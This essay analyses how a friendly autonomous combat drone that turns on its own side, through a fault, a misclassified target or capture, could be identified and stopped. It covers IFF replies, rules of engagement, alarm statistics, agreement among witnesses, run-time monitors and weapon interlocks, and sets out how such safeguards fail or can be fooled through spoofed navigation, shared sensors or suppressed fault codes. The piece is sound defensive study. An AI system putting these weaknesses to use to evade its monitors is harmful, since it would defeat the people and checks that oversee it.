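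Many small drones cannot carry secure IFF equipment at all. In May 2024 a US Marine officer, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Pruden, said that 40 percent of the drones Israel knocked out were its own. *Israel Is Shooting Down A Lot Of Its Own Drones* (Trevithick, 2024) notes that he did not say where this happened or over what period. The figure is a foreign officer's remark, not an Israeli finding. It is also a share of the drones knocked out, so it does not show what proportion of Israel's drones were lost this way. Pruden plausibly explained that troops may have only seconds to react to a small drone, so they shoot if they cannot identify it immediately.

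### How the rule protects a rogue aircraft

In all these cases the people who fired had no friendly reply on their screens, did not believe the one they had, or have not yet explained what they saw. The sensible response is to make replies more reliable and harder to ignore. The US Navy has done much of this since the Gettysburg incident. It found that the IFF problem affected other ships too, began correcting the software, and introduced 15 training initiatives. It also spent more than $55 million to address deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system that controls these ships' air defence weapons.

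All of these improvements would also protect a CCA that had turned on its own side. A destroyer with repaired software would display the CCA's friendly reply more reliably, and a better-trained crew would be more reluctant to fire at it. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a Station HYPO blog post about the Gettysburg, describes Mode 5 as commonly the final check a ship makes before it engages a target, and the rogue CCA would pass that check.

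Even a frightened crew might follow the rule and spare the CCA after it had launched its first missile. The 1993 study found that crews in immediate danger hold fire only when they are highly confident that a target is not an enemy, and a valid encrypted reply gives them that confidence. A crew that did not see the launch would probably look elsewhere for the attacker.

Expectations can also override what people see. In July 1943, Allied gunners off Sicily shot down 23 American transport aircraft carrying paratroopers, although the transports were flying an agreed route and showing the correct lights. The gunners had just endured two days of German air attacks and, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, "saw what they expected to see". With a CCA, the mistake would be to see an attacker as friendly. A crew that has watched a friendly symbol behave normally for two hours will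 tend to interpret its turn towards the tanker as a refuelling approach.

None of this justifies trusting friendly replies less in general. Forces have repeatedly shot down friendly aircraft by accident over three decades, while an armed uncrewed aircraft that attacks its own side and still replies correctly remains hypothetical. If crews felt free to disregard a reply whenever an aircraft behaved oddly, they would almost certainly shoot down more healthy aircraft than rogue ones.

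Absolute protection also has a drawback. During the 1991 Gulf War, commanders forbade Patriot batteries to fire at aircraft. The batteries shot down no friendly aircraft, despite many unauthorised flights through the areas they defended, but they contributed almost nothing to defence against enemy aircraft. A better rule would protect aircraft that reply correctly by default, but allow an exception for one particular aircraft. Rules of engagement can already allow this when an aircraft commits a hostile act, but a crew looking at a friendly symbol may be slow to recognise the act as hostile.

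### Codes that report a fault

An uncrewed aircraft could warn the crew by reporting its own trouble through its IFF equipment. *Even More Ground Rules and Assumptions*, the designers' briefing notes for an early US uncrewed combat air vehicle (UCAV) programme, suggests reserving some IFF codes for a complete data link failure, a stopped engine, an electrical failure or an aborted mission. According to the notes, most uncrewed aircraft of the time carried transponders that crews set by hand before launch, but the UCAV's electronics would be able to change the codes in flight.

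Civil aircraft already declare emergencies by sending 7700, one of 4,096 numerical codes in the ordinary, unencrypted part of the IFF system. A CCA could send a fault code in that mode while still answering encrypted queries as a friend. Nearby crews would then see that a friendly aircraft was in trouble, rather than just a friendly symbol, and the warning would not depend on the failed data link.

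For this to work, the forces would have to agree on the codes beforehand and train people to recognise them. According to the briefing notes, the control station would also need an IFF interrogator for the operator to see the warning. Other platforms would need interrogators too. In 1993 many fighters had transponders but no interrogators, which were more expensive.

The method's main weakness is that the aircraft can report only the faults it detects. If its mission software has misclassified the tanker as an enemy bomber but is otherwise running normally, the transponder will send no fault code. An intruder in control of the aircraft could suppress the code. An electrical failure could shut down the transponder before it sent anything, unless the transponder had its own power supply.

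Fault codes can also cause false alarms. A CCA that has lost its data link will usually be harmless, and an enemy might imitate the unencrypted code to make a working aircraft look faulty. A fault code therefore cannot justify shooting, but it could give the F-22 pilot a reason to investigate an odd turn at once and move the tanker meanwhile. That makes fault codes worth having, since most of the necessary equipment is already on the aircraft.

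### Withdrawing the key

Another option is to remove the secret key the aircraft needs to give a valid encrypted reply. The friendly mark would then disappear from displays, whatever the mission software was doing. But people can remove a key only if they can reach the equipment that holds it. People inserted Mark XII keys by hand, so nobody on the ground could remove one from an aircraft in flight.

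Automatic code changes do not solve this. The Mark XV would have started with a "seed" key and generated each new code from it until someone supplied a new seed. A rogue aircraft that took off with a valid seed would have kept generating correct codes.

A CCA could instead have a circuit that erases the aircraft's key on command. The command would have to bypass the mission software and travel over a link that still worked. An enemy who had captured the aircraft would try to block the command. There appears to be no public information on whether current CCA have such a circuit.

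The alternative is to leave the rogue aircraft with its old key and give everyone else a new one. This requires no action by the CCA, but every friendly transponder and interrogator in the area must switch together. About 25,000 Mark XII sets were in use in 1993, which gives some idea of how many devices might share a system. Any aircraft that missed the change would stop giving valid replies, so commanders trying to identify one rogue aircraft could put several healthy ones at risk from their own air defences.

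Even a successful withdrawal only makes the CCA an unknown. Near a carrier, defenders could destroy it within a minute or two. Over a large defended area, crews might keep treating it as a possible friend with a broken transponder. The tanker's safety would then depend on a rule that was not written for this situation.

### Re-marking the track

Commanders could also leave the transponder alone and change the CCA's label shown on other platforms. Ships and aircraft share radar contacts, called tracks, over data links such as Link 16. If an authorised person changed the label from friendly to one that warned of danger, every connected crew could see it within moments. This needs nothing from the CCA itself, so it could work even if the aircraft had been captured or had faulty software. The change is also easy to reverse if the alarm proves false.

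Somebody first has to know that something is wrong and have permission to change the label. In 1994 the AWACS crew had the relevant information about the Black Hawks but never labelled them. The network must also be working, because a crew that missed the update would still see the aircraft labelled as a friend. Air Force Times reported that Link 16 went down for about three hours on the evening of the Gettysburg incident, and the ship had lost the link repeatedly in the preceding days.

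A crew that did receive the new label would still be getting a valid reply from the CCA to its own interrogator, so the force would need to decide beforehand which should take priority. Re-marking would be useless if the reply always took priority. But if the shared label always did, one mistaken entry or one intruder on the network could remove the protection from a healthy aircraft. A sensible compromise would be to use the label to warn crews and hold back other aircraft, but make permission to fire a separate decision.

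The label can also end up on the wrong aircraft. According to the 1993 study, when two aircraft fly close together, a radar may stop distinguishing them and lose track of which is which. The study also describes "guilt by association", an informal rule under which pilots assume that aircraft flying with a known enemy are hostile too, and notes that they could mistake a friendly fighter chasing an enemy for a hostile one. An F-22 pursuing the re-marked CCA would run this risk of misidentification, as would the tanker once the CCA got close enough for their radar echoes to merge.

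## Deciding that a friendly aircraft has become a threat

Before anyone fires at the CCA approaching the tanker, someone has to decide that it has become a threat. That decision requires a standard for when a friendly aircraft counts as a threat, and evidence that this one meets it. US forces already have a standard that nearly fits. The evidence is harder to get, because early signs usually have harmless explanations and convincing ones may not appear until after the CCA has launched its missile.

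### What counts as a hostile act

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when forces may fight. In the US military they start from the Standing Rules of Engagement, last updated in 2005, and commanders adapt them to each theatre or mission. Up to nine levels of command may add detail, according to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*. The 2005 document was still the baseline in March 2026, according to Military.com's *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026).

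Parts of the document are secret, but the Department of Defense (2023) released a censored copy in response to a freedom-of-information request. Three of its definitions bear on a rogue CCA:

- A **hostile act** is "an attack or other use of force" against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that it has designated for protection. Using force to obstruct the mission of US forces also counts.
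- **Hostile intent** is "the threat of imminent use of force" against the same people and property. Anyone, at any level, may judge whether force is imminent from the facts known at the time, and imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".
- **Unit self-defence** is a commander's right and obligation to respond to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. It includes defending other US forces nearby.

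The definition of hostile intent concerns a threat of force. Neither it nor the definition of a hostile act mentions the attacker's nationality or state of mind, so an aircraft can meet either definition without anyone intending harm. Under the literal wording, a CCA that fires at a US tanker has committed a hostile act, even if its operator did not want it to fire. A US destroyer close enough to help could then defend the tanker under unit self-defence.

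The drafters probably had somebody else's forces in mind. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a US Army legal handbook, quotes the official definition of such rules, which concerns combat with "other forces encountered". That phrase is a poor fit for an aircraft that took off from the same base. The standing rules also call for warning an attacker, when time permits, and giving it a chance to withdraw. A spoken warning would not work on a CCA. The closest equivalent is an order to turn away, so trying an override would be a sensible way to meet this requirement. The handbook adds that de-escalation is not compulsory, so a crew that had run out of time would not have to try an override.

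The right to use force in self-defence lasts only while the attacker keeps committing hostile acts or showing hostile intent. This rule is hard to apply to a machine. If a CCA has fired one missile and turned for home with another on board, whether it is still a threat depends on what caused the first shot, and the people watching would have to guess the cause. A one-off mechanical failure may be over, but a CCA whose software classifies every tanker as a bomber will probably attack the next tanker too.

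Defending an allied tanker would be collective self-defence, which only the President or the Secretary of Defense may authorise. They would normally authorise it when planning a combined operation, but a destroyer captain would need to know whether the authorisation covered that ally. Allied ships would also follow their own national rules, and countries disagree about what self-defence permits.

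Whether the aircraft under attack has people in it also matters. In *The Problematic Nexus*, Klein, a US Navy officer, argues that the "self" in unit self-defence means people, so an uncrewed aircraft has no such right. If he is correct, an attack on the crewed tanker would justify an immediate response, but an attack on a neighbouring CCA might not. Klein admits that the point is debatable, and the definition of a hostile act refers to "US forces" without saying that anyone has to be on board. He proposes designating uncrewed aircraft as essential to the mission in advance, which would allow friendly forces to protect them.

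All of this would be hard to work out in a few minutes. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) attributes many soldiers' and commanders' incomplete understanding of self-defence when they deploy partly to "definitional imprecision" in the 2005 rules. Those soldiers and commanders were dealing with human enemies. A sentence stating that the definitions apply to friendly uncrewed aircraft would remove at least one source of hesitation.

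### Where the texts are silent

Censors removed the most relevant parts of the standing rules from the public copy. In the chapter on air operations, they cut the list of signs that an airborne object has hostile intent. They also cut the conditions under which aircrews may engage an airborne object and those under which an area air defence commander may order them to. The classified text may cover a friendly aircraft that has become a threat, but outsiders cannot tell.

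The surviving text is a list of things to consider before firing in self-defence, including difficulty in identifying the object, whether it is uncrewed or in distress, and whether its crew has lost control of it. It also mentions "derelict" objects and refers readers to a separate instruction.

The closest public text to this scenario is an earlier edition of that instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Aircraft Piracy (Hijacking) and Destruction of Derelict Airborne Objects* (2001). It added uncrewed aircraft to a list of possible derelicts that already included balloons, kites and non-nuclear missiles. It also included the agency operating an object among those that could report losing control of it.

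The procedure would be far too slow for the tanker. A duty officer at the National Military Command Center in Washington would convene a conference, ask for the object's position, altitude and remaining fuel time, find a command able to destroy it, and forward the request to the Secretary of Defense. The instruction makes an exception for immediate responses but leaves the details to another directive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were worried about a runaway object endangering air traffic or people on the ground, and a CCA manoeuvring to attack is hardly derelict in that sense.

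US law on defending bases against drones comes closer to useful wording. The U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* authorises action against the threat that an uncrewed aircraft "poses to the safety or security" of a protected site, whatever the operator's purpose. But the law protects specified facilities and assets, which is a different task from protecting a tanker over the sea. The guidance on applying it is also deliberately loose. The Department of War says in its *C-UAS Policy in the US Homeland* that it avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" so that commanders could use their judgement. This is reasonable near a base, where most drones are unwelcome, but most CCA near a tanker will be there to take on fuel or protect it.

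### The evidence and when it arrives

A crew may have five kinds of evidence that a CCA is attacking. The timings in the table are rough inferences from how such aircraft work.

| Evidence | When it arrives | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry that disagrees with radar | Possibly minutes before an attack | Jamming, a delayed message, or two radar tracks swapped by mistake |
| A refused command | Within seconds of the controller sending one | Lost link, a recent handover to another controller, or a safety limit that blocks the manoeuvre |
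| A course towards friendly positions | Often minutes before an attack | Refuelling, a return to base, or pursuit of an enemy |
| Weapon release | Perhaps less than a minute before impact | An authorised shot at an enemy near the tanker |
| Reports from the people under attack | Usually after the first weapon arrives | An enemy attack or an accident on board |

Telemetry is the data the aircraft sends about its own position and condition. A destroyer can compare the reported position with its own radar track. A large, lasting gap might mean that the aircraft is receiving false navigation signals or that an intruder is sending false reports. Small gaps are normal. At 500 knots, for example, an aircraft travels about a kilometre during a four-second message delay. The comparison cannot detect mistaken identity, because a CCA that has misclassified the tanker will still report its own position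 correctly.

A better comparison would use the target's position. If a CCA sends its target's coordinates with its request to fire, the operator's console could check them against the last reported position of every friendly aircraft. A match with the tanker would reveal the mistake before the CCA fired. This is probably the most valuable check available, but it needs up-to-date friendly positions, and it would not work if the aircraft fired without requesting permission, as a captured one might.

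An aircraft that acknowledges an order to turn left and then flies straight on is much more worrying than one that acknowledges nothing, which may just have lost its link. A controller who is unsure can order a small turn as a test, which takes seconds and has almost no downside. If the aircraft obeys, an override will probably work, though the software may still have the wrong target.

An aircraft's course towards friendly forces is easy to see but can be misread. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, already fighting Iranian gunboats, saw an aircraft flying straight towards it. Trsek recounts that the aircraft had left an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft, and that it was late and more than three miles from the centre of its air corridor. The ship received two transponder codes, one suggesting a military aircraft and the other a civilian one. The captain had less than four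 minutes before the aircraft would be close enough to threaten the ship, and he shot it down. It was an Iranian airliner, and all 290 people on board died.

Some of the contrary evidence was on the ship. Crew members gave conflicting accounts of whether the aircraft was descending, but the ship's combat system recorded a steady climb, and it detected no targeting radar from the aircraft. Trsek quotes an observation from the aftermath that "the mind may reject incongruent data", which seems a fair description. The captain had reasons to expect an attack. An Iranian F-14 had approached another US ship the day before, and after the attack on the frigate USS Stark, commanders had received rules that did not require them to wait for someone to shoot first.

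A tanker crew would normally expect a CCA to be approaching to refuel, so an attack would look to them like a refuelling approach. But if they had just heard about one rogue CCA, they might see the next ordinary approach as an attack. A CCA's course alone should therefore lead the crew to do very little more than query the controller and change the tanker's course.

An unauthorised weapon release is the strongest evidence on the list. A person has to order every shot from a CCA, so the operator should know at once if one left without an order. But there is little time to respond, because a missile averaging an illustrative 2,000 knots covers 20 nautical miles in 36 seconds. By then, shooting down the CCA cannot save the tanker from that missile, though it may prevent another launch. An operator who approved the shot in good faith may also see no discrepancy.

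People under attack can usually tell that they have been hit, but they may not know who hit them. *Avoiding Fratricide* notes that during the Second World War friendly fire could happen without either the shooter or the victim realising. Better communications have reduced that problem, but they depend on people knowing what to send. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined a friendly-fire incident from the 1991 Gulf War. Army engineers waiting beside a broken-down ammunition carrier neither knew nor used the signals meant to stop friendly troops from firing at them. A tanker crew attacked by a friendly uncrewed aircraft would need to know the equivalent signal and have time to send it.

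### How often an alarm would be right

Software could watch for these signs continuously and raise an alarm. Even a very good monitor's alarms would usually be false, because almost every CCA it watches will be behaving properly.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one sortie in 100,000 goes wrong. A monitor catches 99 percent of those and raises a false alarm in one sound sortie per 1,000. Over ten million sorties:

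- 100 sorties go wrong, and the monitor catches 99 of them.
- 9,999,900 sorties are sound, and the monitor raises a false alarm in about 10,000 of them.
- The share of alarms that are right is 99 ÷ (99 + 10,000), or about 1 percent.

The alarm still raises the probability of a real attack from one in 100,000 to about one in 100, because it is 990 times as likely in a bad sortie as in a sound one. But sound sorties so far outnumber bad ones that, even though false alarms are rare, they outnumber real ones.

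If each of the roughly 1,000 CCA the Air Force eventually wants flew once a day, this monitor would produce a false alarm every day and a real one about every hundred days, so crews would soon learn to ignore it.

If a second, independent monitor of the same quality is added and the alarm sounds only when both flag a sortie, the second monitor confirms 99 percent of the 99 real alarms, leaving about 98. It confirms only one in 1,000 of the 10,000 false alarms, leaving about 10. About 91 percent of the remaining alarms are then right: 98 ÷ (98 + 10). The same fleet would have a false alarm about once in 1,000 days, but the pair would miss about two bad sorties in 100, compared with one for a single monitor.

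The benefit of a second monitor depends on its false alarms being independent of the first's. If both monitors use the same radar, one bad radar track can trigger a false alarm in both. In the extreme case, where every false alarm comes from the shared radar, the second monitor repeats every false alarm of the first, and the joint alarm is still right only about 1 percent of the time. The table uses the same illustrative numbers and assumes that the monitors still miss real attacks independently. It shows that even a small proportion of shared false alarms removes most of the second monitor's benefit.

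| Share of each monitor's false alarms caused by the shared sensor | False joint alarms in ten million sorties | Joint alarms that are right |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 10 | 91% |
| 1 percent | 110 | 47% |
| 10 percent | 1,008 | 9% |
| All | 10,000 | 1% |

If the monitors share just one false alarm in a hundred, the reliability of a joint alarm falls from 91 percent to below 50 percent. To make the joint alarm more trustworthy, engineers should therefore invest in a different kind of sensor before improving either monitor. A radar track and the operator's record of weapon orders would make a good pair, since a fault in one is unlikely to affect the other.

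An enemy could also cause the shared failure on purpose. US senator Gallego (2026) gave a related warning in a letter about the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, saying that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger incidents. False navigation signals across a patrol area could make several working CCA simultaneously appear to be in the wrong place. If friendly ships then shot them down, the enemy would not have needed to fire a missile to destroy them.

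The starting figure of one in 100,000 is a guess, because existing prototypes have flown far too little to measure such rates. The reliability of an alarm depends heavily on this figure. If only one sortie in a million went wrong, a joint alarm from two fully independent monitors would be right about half the time. The rate should also be higher just after a software update, or when another aircraft with the same software has misbehaved.

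This complicates a proposal by Trsek, who wants machines to assess hostile act and hostile intent using measurable quantities such as heading, range and closing speed. Commanders would set the confidence a machine needed before it could use force. This has the advantage of making people decide, before they are frightened, how much risk to accept. But when the monitor in the example above raises an alarm, the probability that an attack is under way is 1 percent, even though the monitor recognises 99 percent of attacks. Any threshold has to apply to a probability that accounts for how rare attacks are, and how high that probability must be before anyone fires is a separate judgement.

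### Other aircraft as witnesses

Nearby aircraft could provide some of the missing independent evidence. Each could compare the suspect aircraft's assigned task and reported position with its own sensor data, then send its conclusion to the others. An F-22 pilot flying alongside might see that a CCA had opened its weapons bay, which the destroyer's radar might not detect. Aircraft observing from different angles are also less likely to all confuse the same two tracks.

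Reports from other CCA are weaker evidence than their number suggests. If the aircraft all run the same autonomy core, they may all misclassify the tanker in the same way, and three matching reports would then be little better than one. Reports from crewed aircraft, ships and CCA with another company's software would be stronger evidence.

A witness may also be faulty, or send conflicting reports to different aircraft. Lamport, Shostak and Pease analysed this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which generals must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. The loyal generals must all reach the same decision, and must adopt the commander's order if the commander is loyal. With unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* faulty ones, so it needs four members to tolerate one faulty member and seven to tolerate two.

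Three aircraft are too few to agree reliably, even when only one is faulty. Suppose the F-22 sends a message, either "threat" or "safe", to two CCA, A and B, and each repeats to the other what it received. If A receives "threat" but B reports receiving "safe", either B is faulty or the F-22 sent two different messages. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot determine which aircraft is faulty.

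Adding a third CCA, C, solves the problem. If B is faulty, A receives "threat" from the F-22 and C and "safe" from B, so it goes with the majority. C does the same. If the F-22 is faulty, it might send "threat" to A and B and "safe" to C. The three CCA then tell each other what they received, so each has two reports of "threat" and one of "safe", and they all reach the same conclusion.

A four-aircraft flight can therefore reach agreement with one rogue among its members. If the rogue shoots down one of the others, or jamming cuts one off, only three remain and agreement is no longer guaranteed. The patrol described earlier, with one F-22 and two CCA, has only three members to begin with. The destroyer could serve as the fourth if it can exchange messages with all three. The proof also assumes that messages arrive and that each receiver can tell who sent them, and an enemy will try hard to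 prevent both.

The aircraft can also agree on something false. In the example with the faulty F-22, all three CCA accepted "threat" although the sender was unreliable. The method keeps members of the flight from disagreeing about whether they are under attack. To establish whether the attack is real, several members have to make their own observations, using sensors that don't fail together, and share each observation by the same method.

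Signed messages reduce the number of members needed to deal with one fault to three, provided that nobody can forge another member's signature. A can ask B for the F-22's original message, and B cannot invent a signed "safe". If the F-22 signed two contradictory messages, A and B can compare them and see that it is faulty. Each aircraft needs its own signing key, because a secret key shared by the whole flight would show only that a message came from somebody in the flight, and the rogue CCA would have that key too.

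## Safeguards built into the aircraft

The crews around a rogue CCA need time and working radios to agree that it is a threat. Equipment on board the CCA can act without either, perhaps before anyone on the tanker notices a problem. It might block a missile launch, turn the aircraft back from a boundary or send it home. But engineers have to choose the response before take-off, and every option can endanger somebody.

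### What "safe" means for an armed aircraft

A fail-safe system responds to a failure by stopping in a way that limits harm. A train's air brakes are fail-safe because they come on when the pressure drops. A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure, usually because a spare component takes over. Flight controls have to be fail-operational because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air for repairs.

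After a failure, a CCA's flight controls should keep working, but its weapons should stop. This only works if a fault in the mission software cannot spread to the equipment that locks the weapons. The US Department of Defense's 2021 safety guide therefore recommends "physically and functionally" partitioning safety-significant software, which roughly means running it on separate hardware and giving it a separate job.

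The guide consists of 36 short rules, called precepts, of which nine are for programme managers, twelve for operation and fifteen for design. One design precept calls for a "preconfigured safe state" that the system enters after a serious failure. The guide defines a safe state as one in which the risk is acceptable for what the system is doing and where. For example, armed weapons are unsafe in storage but acceptable during an attack on an enemy. A CCA attacking a friendly tanker that it has mistaken for an enemy bomber would therefore be in an acceptable state according to its own information.

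Circling, returning to base and crashing are each unsafe in some places. A CCA that circles 20 miles from the tanker may keep the tanker within missile range until the CCA runs out of fuel. If it flies home, it approaches a crowded base with live weapons and a possible fault, and the guide lists an unsafe return to base among its safety concerns. Crashing ends the threat to the tanker but may kill people on the destroyer below. A crash on land may also leave a missile where an enemy can collect it.

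A sensible preset would lock the weapons first, then send the aircraft to an empty area chosen for that patrol, but this still assumes the aircraft knows where it is. In his 2018 briefing on the draft guide, Fornoff listed "fail safe autonomy" among the subjects with no meaningful safety guidance or policy. The 2021 precepts fill part of that gap by calling for a safe state, but each programme still has to choose one.

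### How run-time assurance works

Mission software is too complex for engineers to test in every situation it might meet. Run-time assurance avoids having to trust it completely, by adding a simple, verified monitor that takes over when the complex software is about to break a safety limit. The monitor repeats four steps throughout the flight:

1. The mission software proposes an action, such as holding the present heading for another second.
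2. The monitor predicts where that action would leave the aircraft.
3. It checks whether a verified backup, such as a fixed turn away from a boundary, could still keep the aircraft within its limits from there.
4. If the backup could still do so, the aircraft carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately.

The monitor has to act early, because an aircraft that has reached a boundary no longer has room to turn.

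The rule can be stated formally. Let *x* be the aircraft's present state, including its position, height and velocity, and let *a* be the proposed action. Let *N*(*x*, *a*) be every state the aircraft might pass through during the next time step, allowing for wind and prediction errors. Finally, let *R* be the set of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the aircraft within its limits until it reaches a holding pattern, and then stay there while its fuel lasts. The switching rule is:

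- If every state in *N*(*x*, *a*) belongs to *R*, carry out *a*.
- Otherwise, carry out the backup's action.

An aircraft that starts in *R* will then stay in *R*. Either the monitor has confirmed that the next step is recoverable, or the backup is flying, and the backup by definition keeps a recoverable aircraft recoverable. The proof holds whatever action the mission software proposes, but it assumes that the measurements are correct, the prediction covers what the aircraft might actually do, and the backup works.

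Suppose a CCA is flying at 500 knots, or about 257 metres a second, straight at a boundary it must not cross. Its backup manoeuvre is a level 3 g turn, which needs about 2,385 metres at that speed. The monitor checks once a second.

| Distance to boundary | Distance after one more second | Monitor's response |
|---:|---:|---|
| 3,000 m | 2,743 m | Allow |
| 2,743 m | 2,486 m | Allow |
| 2,486 m | 2,229 m | Backup turns the aircraft away |

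The aircraft turns with about 100 metres to spare. A real monitor would also allow for the time the aircraft takes to roll into the turn.

This arrangement could have contained the wrong turn on the autonomy core's first live flight, which Search corrected himself. A monitor would have let the aircraft fly the wrong way for a while, then turned it back before it left the marked area.

The 2021 guide cites a published standard for uncrewed aircraft, ASTM F3269-17, as an example of this design. The guide's broader term is "deterministic checkpoint", a point where a person or predictable software reviews the autonomy software's planned actions. Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can verify it much more thoroughly than a trained model.

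They also have to keep the monitor verified. According to the guide, software that keeps learning after approval invalidates that approval, so new behaviour should not affect safety functions until somebody has validated it. For a CCA, this is a good reason to update the monitor separately and far less often than the mission software.

### Evidence from flight tests

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has used the same principle in service since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. By the early 2020s the US Air Force credited it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had passed out during hard turns.

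Its designers ranked three requirements, in order: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. Collision prevention came last because pilots would soon switch off a system that kept seizing the controls. Similarly, if the monitor on an armed CCA often blocked good shots, commanders would want to loosen the monitor's limits.

The X-62A, a modified F-16 that can fly under experimental software, is a closer comparison to a CCA. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, counted 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. The flights included mock dogfights with a crewed F-16. The pilots on board the X-62A could switch the software off, but did not need to during the dogfights.

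These tests show that trained software can manoeuvre near another aircraft under close supervision, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if a pilot had to step in on one flight in eight on average, there would be about a 6 percent chance of 21 flights in a row without an intervention. The X-62A could also hand control to a human pilot on board, whereas a CCA's backup has to fly the aircraft by itself.

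Terrain is an unusually easy hazard for a monitor to handle, because it is fixed and mapped, and pulling up nearly always helps. Preventing attacks on friendly forces is harder because those forces move and no single response is so reliably helpful.

### When the limit depends on who is a friend

The backup for a weapon is simply to hold fire, which works at any moment before release but not afterwards. The monitor has to determine whether the target is friendly, but it doesn't have to make difficult predictions about turns and distances.

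Suppose the mission software misclassifies a friendly tanker as an enemy bomber and sends the monitor a request to fire. The monitor approves the request because enemy bombers are on the list of permitted targets. This can happen even if the monitor's code is correct, because the verification showed only that the monitor would block shots at aircraft labelled as friendly.

Fornoff's briefing recommended separate deterministic software to set limits on autonomous functions. For this task, that software must also get its information independently of the functions it monitors.

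The tanker's IFF transponder could identify it as friendly. If the CCA carries an interrogator, the monitor can query the target just before weapon release and block the shot if it receives a valid friendly reply. IFF is well suited to this check because the monitor would only have to recognise a friend.

Checking for a friendly transponder reply before firing would not protect a tanker whose transponder was silent. The check must also sit outside the mission software, so that a fault there cannot skip it. A friendly reply would have to block the shot outright, because if the software counted it as one piece of evidence among many, a confident misclassification could outweigh it.

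The uncrewed aircraft, as well as the operator's console, could check a target's position against those of friendly aircraft. The onboard check would still work if the link failed shortly after the operator approved a shot. It would have to allow for how far friendly aircraft might have moved since their last reported positions, because a tanker flying at 400 knots covers more than 13 nautical miles in two minutes.

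### Locks on the weapons

An interlock physically or electronically prevents an action until certain conditions hold. Crewed fighters have used one for decades, since a pilot normally has to set a master arm switch before the release button will work. On a CCA, the equivalent might work as follows:

1. The ground crew loads the missiles as late as practical, and the launch circuit stays without power during take-off and transit.
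2. When the aircraft reaches its patrol area, the controller sends an arming command, which closes one switch in the circuit.
3. The mission software finds a target and asks permission to fire.
4. The operator sends a release consent for that target, valid for perhaps 20 seconds. A small receiver outside the mission software checks the code and closes a second switch.
5. If the consent expires before launch, or the aircraft detects a serious fault, the circuit opens again.

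This is an illustration, as the Air Force has not published the design of the CCA's weapon circuit. The separate receiver matters most, because if the mission software passed the consent to the missile, a fault in that software might launch a missile without any consent. When the software has no way to close the second switch, its launch commands alone cannot release a missile.

Two switches also protect against accidental firing, provided they don't fail together. A short circuit that closed both would defeat them, as would a single computer that controlled both. The US Department of Defense guide includes a precept that designers should minimise failures with a single or common cause.

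Tying consent to a position would also protect against some honest mistakes, such as the one on the Yugiri, where the gun had locked on to the wrong object. If an operator's consent included the intended target's coordinates, the receiver could reject it when the missile's guidance pointed elsewhere. This check could not stop an attack if the operator had chosen the tanker's coordinates after mistaking the tanker for a bomber.

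The guide's wording reflects the difference between these errors. Designers should "prevent" unintended firing, but only "minimize the potential" for firing at friends. A circuit can keep a missile on the rail without any information about the target, but protecting a friend requires recognising one. Under another precept, designers should "prevent" firing into the system itself or into other friendly uncrewed systems. Read literally, this protects a neighbouring CCA more strictly than a crewed tanker. This is probably because the precept concerns objects in the line of fire, which designers can use geometry to avoid hitting.

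One precept weakens the lock considerably by allowing firing with the consent of either a human or a "control entity", the latter under criteria that an operator has set or verified beforehand. The guide's definition of a control entity includes software, so a programme could follow the precept while letting one piece of software authorise another to fire. Air Force policy rules this out for the CCA by requiring a person to authorise each weapon release.

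### No-fire areas

A no-fire area is a volume of airspace into which the aircraft must not shoot. Mechanical end-stops enforce this kind of limit on an anti-aircraft gun. On a CCA, a monitor can enforce it by comparing the missile's predicted path with a stored map. The restriction has to apply to that path as well as the aircraft's position, because a CCA outside the area could otherwise fire into it.

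The main advantage is that the monitor doesn't have to identify other aircraft. If commanders reserve a block of airspace for refuelling, the CCA will hold fire there even if its software has classified every tanker as an enemy bomber. A fixed block also works better than a circle around each tanker, because the monitor doesn't need current reports of the tankers' positions.

But an enemy aircraft that enters the block gains the same protection. Commanders could rely on crewed fighters and ships to defend the block, which seems acceptable near a tanker. Over a whole battlefield, there may be so many friendly aircraft that the no-fire areas would leave the CCA with nothing to do. False navigation signals could also shift the aircraft's calculated position, so that the monitor protected the wrong airspace.

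### What happens when the link fails

A lost-link rule tells the aircraft what to do when it stops receiving valid messages from its controller. The aircraft might keep flying for a set time, climb to regain the signal, circle in a reserved area or return to a base. The 2021 guide recommends that operators be able to set alternative recovery points before or during a mission, which would help if the first base were under attack.

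Choosing how long an aircraft should wait after losing its link is difficult, because links often drop out briefly. An aircraft that turned for home after every two-second gap would be useless, but a five-minute wait could give it time to reach the tanker. Separate timers for the weapon circuit and the flight path would solve much of this problem. The weapon circuit could lock within seconds, when locking it would do little harm to the mission, while the aircraft continued its patrol until a longer timer ran out.

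Under that rule, an enemy could disarm every CCA in the area by jamming the link. Armed forces facing heavy jamming therefore want weapons that can finish an attack on their own. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes drones that Ukraine used against Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators chose the groups of targets, but the drones' software could adjust their flight after they lost the radio signal, pick out targets and detonate the drones on impact. Russia's V2U, a drone with a warhead, can reportedly carry out the whole attack without an operator, including choosing the target.

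A compromise would let a CCA attack only targets that a person had selected before the link failed. This rule is fairly clear for one stationary radar but soon becomes unclear for a group of moving targets. Just Security gives the example of an approved tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive, so that it is uncertain whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks. In the air, a friendly tanker aircraft might fly through the area where the CCA was searching for bombers that had split up. An approval that expired after a minute would limit that danger, but it would also prevent some valid attacks.

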